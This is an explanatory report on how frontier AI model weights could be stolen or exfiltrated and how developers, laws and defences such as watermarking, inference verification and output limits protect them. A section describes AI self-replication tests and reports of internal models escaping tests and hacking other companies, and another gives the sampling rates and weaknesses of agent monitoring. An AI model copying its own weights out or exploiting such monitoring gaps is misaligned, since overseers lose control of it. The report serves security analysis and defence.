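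There is less evidence for compression of 100-fold or more. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to 0.1 bits each, or 160-fold. The unpacked weights were numerically close to the originals, and by this measure larger models generally seemed easier to compress. But the researchers lacked the resources to run full tests on the Llama models, so they did not show that this one still worked well. The earlier estimate of a one-day theft is therefore speculative. The six-day estimate has better support, but only from a model hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones.

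### Hiding the data in a model's answers

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had to hide the weights inside a public service's normal output. In their scenario, the thief controls the server that runs the model and can read its weights. The thief slightly changes the answers sent to many fake accounts so that each answer carries a little hidden data. The amount of hidden data sent out each day is the data each account receives per day, times the number of accounts, times the share of that data that can carry hidden content.

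One estimate uses a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly calibrated to GPT-4, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that the thief can use up to 200,000 accounts a day and that hidden weight data can make up at most 10% of the output. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, at most 0.6 gigabytes of weight data would leave each day. At that rate, the theft would take 6,000 days (over 16 years) without compression, or about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than 4 days with it. The kind of output a service sends can therefore matter as much as how far the thief compresses the model.

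The estimate leaves out some of the thief's difficulties. Compressing the model on the developer's own server would take computing power that someone might notice. Brown and colleagues also assumed a fixed daily chance of detection, although a more active thief would probably be easier to catch.

### Making stolen weights less useful or easier to trace

The same study tested three defences that change the weights. One fine-tuned the model so that its weights had fewer of the regularities that compression relies on. This made compression only 3–10% less effective, which would add less than a day to a six-day theft.

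Another was to keep changing the weights while the model was in use, which is possible because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers. In a model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others, the attention scores depend on two matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_Qᵀ·W_K. The server can replace W_K with O·W_K and make a compensating change to W_Q so that the product stays the same. If it periodically switches to a new matrix O, pieces that a thief copied at different times won't fit together.

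The weakness of this defence is that the product never changes, so a thief can use it to convert the pieces into a common form. Brown and colleagues showed they could recover useful weights for a single layer with few resources. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, but they still concluded that the defence was not enough by itself.

They thought most highly of forensic watermarks, which help the developer trace a stolen copy. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights, which together encode a 128-bit message recording when and where that copy was in use. The message includes extra bits so that the developer can still read it after some damage. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits changed, and they could still recover the whole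 message.

They did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. They also did not report whether it survives the study's own compression method, which used up to a billion tokens of repair training, about 800 times as many as the watermark test. A developer also needs to see the stolen weights to read the message. That would be easy after a public leak like Miqu, but not possible if a government kept its copy secret.

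### Checking answers for hidden data

To hide data in a model's answers, a thief must change what the model would otherwise have written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking for such changes.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one at random. The random numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so someone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. Under the proposal, the developer logs the prompt, answer and seed for every request. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of these records and checks whether the model would have chosen the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

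Even an honest server sometimes produces a different token. GPUs round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the probabilities. In the researchers' experiments, this left about 2% of tokens uncertain. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token, and flags the ones that are too unlikely.

This greatly reduces how much data a thief can hide. A thief who can choose freely among 100,000 tokens can hide about 17 bits in each choice, since log₂(100,000) is about 16.6. If the checking server would accept only two tokens, the thief can hide one bit, and if it would accept only one token, the thief can hide nothing.

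Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. With the largest, a Qwen model, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for hidden data, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

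The likely number of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. On a service with millions of users, that difference could determine whether a security team has time to investigate the alarms.

Compression would cancel out some of the benefit. If all 20 gigabytes a day in the earlier calculation left through the model's answers, a 200-fold slowdown would stretch the 100-day theft to about 55 years. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut that to about three and a half years, which might still be long enough for the model to become obsolete.

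The method protects only against theft by this route. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't tamper with the checking server or the logs, and can't predict which answers the server will check. They exclude physical theft and side channels, such as hiding data in the timing of responses. Someone who copied a backup or went through an employee's laptop would avoid the check. The experiments covered only text, and a service that sends images or audio gives a thief far more room to hide data.

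### Could a model copy itself out?

RAND defined its attackers in terms of people, but an AI agent might also try to copy weights, including its own. A model doesn't automatically have access to the file that contains its weights. It receives and produces text, and when it works as an agent, its commands often run on a different computer from the one that holds the weights. To copy itself, it would have to break into that computer, as a human intruder would, unless someone had already given it access, which could happen by accident. The agents that worked unmonitored on a sensitive computing cluster, for example, were in much the same position as a human insider.

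The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models have the skills to replicate themselves. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides the problem into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copy running. The researchers created 20 families of tasks and tested five leading models on them.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Given ten attempts at a task, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 task families, or in 9 when the researchers used the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

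The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved considerably since then, so the 2025 figure probably understates what the best ones can do now.

The tests mostly measure separate steps in simplified environments, but a model trying to escape would have to complete all the steps in order. If each of the four parts had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only about 13% of the time. In a real attempt, the model would also have to get past a security team and limits on outgoing data, and find and pay for a server large enough to run a leading model. The tests also provide little evidence about whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted, because the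 researchers told the models what to do.

According to the Center for AI Safety's 2026 newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, internal models at the two companies got out of their tests and hacked other companies. No public evidence shows that the models took any weights. An agent can attack a computer over the internet while its own weights stay on the developer's server.

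## How well do developers protect weights today?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their weights, but probably could not stop a capable government that made a serious effort. People familiar with security assessments of the two companies told the *Financial Times* this in December 2026, and Anthropic's own disclosures are broadly consistent with it. Other developers have mostly published targets, which are little evidence of what they have achieved.

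### RAND's five security levels

Weight security is usually measured against five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 RAND study. Each level corresponds to one of the study's five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Capable professionals working alone |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
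| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company can reach SL3 with existing methods. It keeps every copy of the weights on a few monitored servers, limits how many people can access them, watches for signs of insider theft, and hires skilled outsiders to attack its systems.

At SL4, the developer has to assume that the attacker knows about flaws nobody else has found and will get into part of the network. The developer therefore needs to isolate the weights more strongly, check suppliers more closely, and protect the weights while a chip is using them.

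SL5 would require networks for training and research with no connection to the outside world, physical limits on how much data can leave, and special hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights. Nevo and colleagues expected some of this to take years to develop, with help from national security agencies. They said only that a developer with these protections could plausibly claim to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights.

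The security levels (SLs) are recommendations without a formal certification, so two assessors could rate the same company differently. A company can also have SL4 protection in one area and SL2 in another, and an attacker will look for the weaker area.

The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially important because SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that RAND estimates a leading state can run more than 100 times a year. A developer at SL3 is therefore exposed to operations that intelligence agencies carry out routinely.

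### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose summary appears in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not verify the report. News summaries of the article don't identify who made the assessments or when, so the ratings may not reflect the companies' most recent work.

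Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal (2026). She considered that level far too low to protect against a state like China.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that other outlets reported. According to the Greek news site Protothema, Anthropic said stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment. Protothema also reported that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli outlet Ynet reported that OpenAI had not immediately responded, so OpenAI's statement probably came later. Ynet also noted that the report contained no evidence of a successful Chinese theft.

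*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, likewise puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's own account of which attackers its defences are meant to stop is better evidence for that company's rating.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic grades its safeguards on a separate scale with a confusingly similar name. Its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic first applied this standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An appendix to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls.

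| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying slow and easier to notice |
| Second employee's approval for access | Stop one person or one stolen account from being enough |
| Approved software only on staff devices | Block malware however it arrives |
| Physical security keys for login | Defeat fake login pages |
| Approved devices only | Keep other computers from logging in to systems with weights |
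| Restrictions on cloud storage | Prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Shorten the time a stolen login is useful |
| Separation between networks | Contain an intruder who gets into a less sensitive system |
| Central monitoring | Find unusual activity quickly |
| Approved network locations only | Make stolen logins useless from elsewhere |

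Most of these measures are standard in companies that take security seriously. The limit on outgoing data depends more than the others on the size of the weights.

Anthropic says it designed ASL-3 to protect against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard isn't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It also isn't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee can meet this definition without any unusual skill.

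The newspaper's rating is more believable because Anthropic excludes these insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and the excluded ones are in the best position to steal weights. Anthropic's controls may well stop some of them, since a second employee has to approve access, but the company does not claim that they will do so reliably. By its own account, Anthropic seems to fall a little short of SL3 as RAND defined it.

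Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. According to ai.rud.is, the appendix on weights lists the same ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. It also claimed that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. That is plausible, but Anthropic is in a poor position to know how secure its rivals are.

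The August appendix gives three reasons why weights are becoming harder to protect. Anthropic is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through its service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

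Any host that runs a model on its own machines needs a copy of the weights there. In February, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and it had separate models for national security customers on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds.

### How well the controls work in practice

A list of controls can't show how well a company applies them, and most of the outside evidence concerns systems that don't hold weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026, testers looking for weaknesses got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party software. Reading staff messages would help an attacker learn who can approve requests and how to imitate them, but the attacker would still have to get past the controls on the weights.

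More is known about how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, which could act as insiders. In August, its monitors checked 25% of the potentially consequential actions that agents took through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If a theft attempt took 100 requests in that other traffic, and each was sampled independently, the monitor would have an 18% chance of checking at least one. With 1,000 requests, the chance would rise to 86%, although the monitor would still have to recognise the theft attempt.

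A staff member of the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking this monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. Mistakes can also last a long time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites a test in which models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's agents caused a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the access to a misconfigured system at an outside evaluator.

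Outside reviewers could give a better idea of how well the weight controls work. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an external review of the Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

### What other developers have committed to

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security as models become more dangerous. It lists measures such as layered defences, restricted access and independent security audits. At the highest level of danger, the requirements apply during development as well as at release.

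Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties with chemical or biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations, so they don't show what level Google has reached.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to limit access to a dangerous model to a small number of experts and to protect it from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The phrase "commercially practicable" leaves Meta considerable room to decide how much security is worth paying for.

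xAI went further in its August 2025 framework and claimed that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. This amounts to claiming something close to SL3, but the framework gives outsiders little detail with which to check it.

In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their main models, so they have less to protect after release, though unreleased versions could still leak or be stolen. Alibaba and ByteDance have kept some of their strongest models closed and, like American companies, still have to protect those weights.

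### Limiting how much data can leave

A developer can make theft much slower by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. This works because text takes up very little space. An eight-GPU server writing 5,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, would send out about 1.7 gigabytes a day. If the developer set the limit just above that, a thief would need most of a year to send out a half-terabyte model, even if the stolen data replaced all of the server's normal output.

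The limit has to apply to each server, because a large service sends out far more data in total. If the same thief controlled 1,000 such servers and could divide the file among them, the theft would take about seven hours. The developer would also have to notice that customers were getting nonsense, which the customers would presumably report quickly.

Research and training are harder to restrict in this way. Engineers regularly move checkpoints between machines and sometimes between data centres, so they need fast connections that can carry the whole file. A developer can separate these connections from the public internet, but it must then prevent an intruder from changing the settings that keep them separate.

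Anthropic describes its limits as restrictions on its network. Nevo and colleagues wanted SL5 systems to have physical limits, such as a connection that cannot carry more than a certain amount of data, whatever software an attacker controls. The basic technology for both is old. The hard part is finding every route out of a large company's systems and limiting each one.

### Requiring a second person's approval

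Banks and software companies have long required two people to approve sensitive actions. For weights, this rule prevents one dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's login, from getting access alone. The rule works best if the system chooses the second person, since a thief could otherwise ask a friend or someone who approves every request.

The approver also has to pay attention. Anthropic's February report describes a similar problem with Claude Code, which often asks a human to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic found that these reviews seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every request was harmless and people had stopped being careful. Requests for weights should be much rarer, which would help approvers stay careful, but only if researchers can do most of their work without requesting weights.

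Approval also doesn't control what happens afterwards. An employee may request access for a good reason and later copy the file. Software that runs the model needs continuous access to the weights, with no human approving each use, so an attacker who takes over that software may avoid the approval step.

### Hardware that hides the weights

Developers can encrypt weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. Someone who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

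When the server starts, its chip signs a record of the software it has loaded. A separate key server checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's own administrator can't read. NVIDIA has offered this feature on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

Confidential computing does not make the weights impossible to steal. The approved software may have a flaw that lets an attacker read them, and someone with physical access may be able to attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to fake the signed record that NVIDIA's protection relies on. The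 attack requires physical access to the server, so confidential computing currently protects much better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest data-centre worker.

The stronger version in RAND's proposals resembles a hardware security module, a device that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. The module can sign a message with a key but has no command for revealing the key. An equivalent device for AI would accept a prompt and return an answer, with no way to read out the weights. Nevo and colleagues wrote that the industry still had to develop such a device.

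Such hardware would suit a finished model better than one in development. Researchers often need to change a model's weights or examine its internal calculations, including to make it safer. Hardware that allows this has to provide more ways to get information out, and each one needs protection.

### What security costs in research time

Stronger security slows research because it separates people from the systems they work on. Rosen said a higher level would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can see. A researcher who now starts an experiment from a laptop might have to go to a secure room, request approval or wait for someone to review new software.

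On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He may extend it if the company hasn't made enough progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

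Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and alignment work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

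Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei said that companies across the industry were using AI to find flaws on this scale. Fixing them must have helped, but until then Anthropic's systems had contained thousands of flaws it didn't know about.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a developer could lose its whole lead to a theft. Its expected lead is its current lead, minus any delay, multiplied by the chance of avoiding such a theft. For a developer six months ahead, a six-week delay that cuts the chance of theft to 5% increases the expected lead if the chance would otherwise have been above about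 27%. For a developer 12 months ahead, the threshold is about 16%.

This calculation assumes that the rival continues at full speed and that the delay achieves nothing else. It also covers only the race with a foreign rival. A developer that worries mainly about a domestic competitor, which is unlikely to steal its weights, has less reason to wait. Money is probably not the main obstacle for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

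### Should governments help or compel?

Most people in this debate agree that governments should help. Intelligence agencies know more than companies do about foreign hackers, and much of what they know is classified. Rosen wants developers to have access to classified threat assessments and government security experts. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case, citing a 150% rise in Chinese hacking activity in 2024, as counted by the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic also describes protecting weights against states as a national security problem that companies and governments have to solve together.

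There is more disagreement about whether developers should be required to improve their security. Anne Neuberger, who has served as a US deputy national security adviser and run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks developers could do much more to protect their models and should "frankly be required to", according to The Free Press Journal. The argument for a requirement is that a developer pays the full cost of its security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A company that slows down voluntarily also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a rule covering both would reduce that risk.

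Amodei has also proposed binding rules that would require developers to assess security before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and would let regulators block them if the risk is unacceptable. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) had already proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results.

Rules written around today's methods may become outdated. Anthropic dropped the detailed lists of required controls in its earlier policy because it found them too rigid. A government could instead set a goal, such as stopping a certain class of attacker, but someone would then have to judge whether a company had met it. The judges would need access to the company's most sensitive systems, as would the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Giving them access conflicts with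 the aim of reducing how many people have it, unless companies can let evaluators use a model without letting them copy it.

Government involvement also carries a risk, because officials who help protect a model may gain more influence over it, and a developer would find it very hard to refuse its own government. Whether that influence is a danger or a benefit depends largely on how much one trusts the government.

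### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework if they train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how they use cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

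The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer could describe protections well below SL3 and comply by doing what it described, although others can criticise the published plan. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. So a developer would not have to report a theft by a foreign agency that used the copy quietly.

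New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

European law is formally stricter. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet this duty. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code's measures include encrypted storage, a record of every device that holds weights, limits on who has access, and confidential computing.

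Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duty applies to all five companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic protects against less sophisticated insiders but excludes insiders with access to weights from the threats it covers, and regulators may have to decide whether that is enough.

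The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because stealing it would add little to what a thief could get for free. As open-weight models improve, the exemption may cover more closed models.

The United States briefly planned to control exports of weights directly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would mainly have affected developers that wanted to run their models in foreign data centres, since a licence requirement would probably not have stopped thieves.

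## Could equally capable models spread without any leak?

Keeping a model's weights secret delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. Some companies publish open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones, and a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers. The harm from a leak therefore depends partly on how soon people could have got a similar model without it.

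### How far behind are open-weight models?

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one number. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

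For each day in that period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's main estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

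The choice of rule matters for a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But its margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which also includes the score of GPT-5.5, released the same week.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it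 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations than short tasks.

The open model, GLM-5.2, was also cheaper, at about $46 per attempt on a simulated network compared with $85 for either Claude model.

AISI warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both made unusually large gains in hacking in April. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed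 the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

The gap was wider on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 on average. So three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model was still much worse at hacking than the leading closed models.

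### Why the benchmark lag may be wrong

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind a private benchmark called WeirdML, found that open models recently lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until it scores well on them. The analysis covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 score levels, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later.

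Other errors can make open models look further behind closed ones than they are. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private test questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the score. The researchers also note that some closed developers may have had access to supposedly private questions, which would inflate their models' scores.

A more basic problem is that nobody can measure a gap until an open model closes it. The figures cover how long open developers took to match older closed models, so we can't tell from them how long today's best will stay ahead. Epoch AI also includes only models with enough public test results. Companies sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and open models lag further behind those.

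The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. For general ability, a lag of six to ten months is probably more realistic than four. The evidence on whether the gap is shrinking is mixed. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, but the WeirdML team found that the overall gap had grown since January 2025.

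### How distillation works

To distil a closed model, a developer sends this "teacher" many prompts, saves its answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce the same ones. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the usual training error is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student already thought that token had a 50% chance, it adds 0.69 to the error. If the student gave it only a 1% chance, it adds 4.6. Training reduces the total, so the student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

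The teacher's reasoning is the most useful thing to copy. Leading models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a student trained only on the final answers has to work out the steps itself. Anthropic therefore shows users a summary instead of the full reasoning. A distiller can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's answers.

Developers routinely distil their own models. The current dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model against its terms of use, often through fake accounts.

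### What US agencies and Anthropic allege

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

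Anthropic gave more detail the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven companies, five of which also appear in the advisory, and published volumes for five of the seven. These volumes cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning to train Qwen models |
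| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly sent Kimi users' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did much the same with its own users' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |

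The total is about 190 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had accused three companies of a combined 16 million exchanges, including 3.4 million by Moonshot AI. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection, or both.

Anthropic says SenseTime, one of the other two companies, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The other, MiniMax, allegedly used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models, probably to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

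### How the accused replied, and what the evidence shows

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless, according to a translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American companies that distil Chinese models. The foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The six companies in the advisory did not immediately respond to Shepard, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

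The ministry is right that the practice is not limited to China. Elon Musk has reportedly admitted that his company xAI used outputs from OpenAI's models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). His admission doesn't answer the separate allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment details.

The advisory names models and purposes, but it offers little evidence that an outsider could check, and some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates those two models to August and September 2025. The agencies also say DeepSeek used the listed models to train V3 and R1, but the first versions of both came out before most of the models on the list. The agencies may have meant later versions or given the wrong period.

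Anthropic's claims are more convincing because the company can see its own traffic, and it describes specific methods and numbers of accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to them. Its totals also include more than training data. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already extracted, and that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and programming.

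The case that K3 learned from Fable is weaker. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that after White House officials made the claim in July, several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations. The main public evidence was that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers.

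A model can pick up another model's name from text on the internet, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot AI distilled Claude on purpose. If Moonshot AI was secretly forwarding requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some "Kimi" answers may also have come from Claude itself. Running the same test on K3's published weights would rule out forwarding, but not the influence of internet text.

### How much time distillation saves

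According to researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind American ones because they have much less computing power. In tests, they are about six and a half months behind. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap. That would have the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

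The two numbers are consistent with each other, but they don't prove the explanation, because better algorithms, published research and skilled staff could also account for some of the difference.

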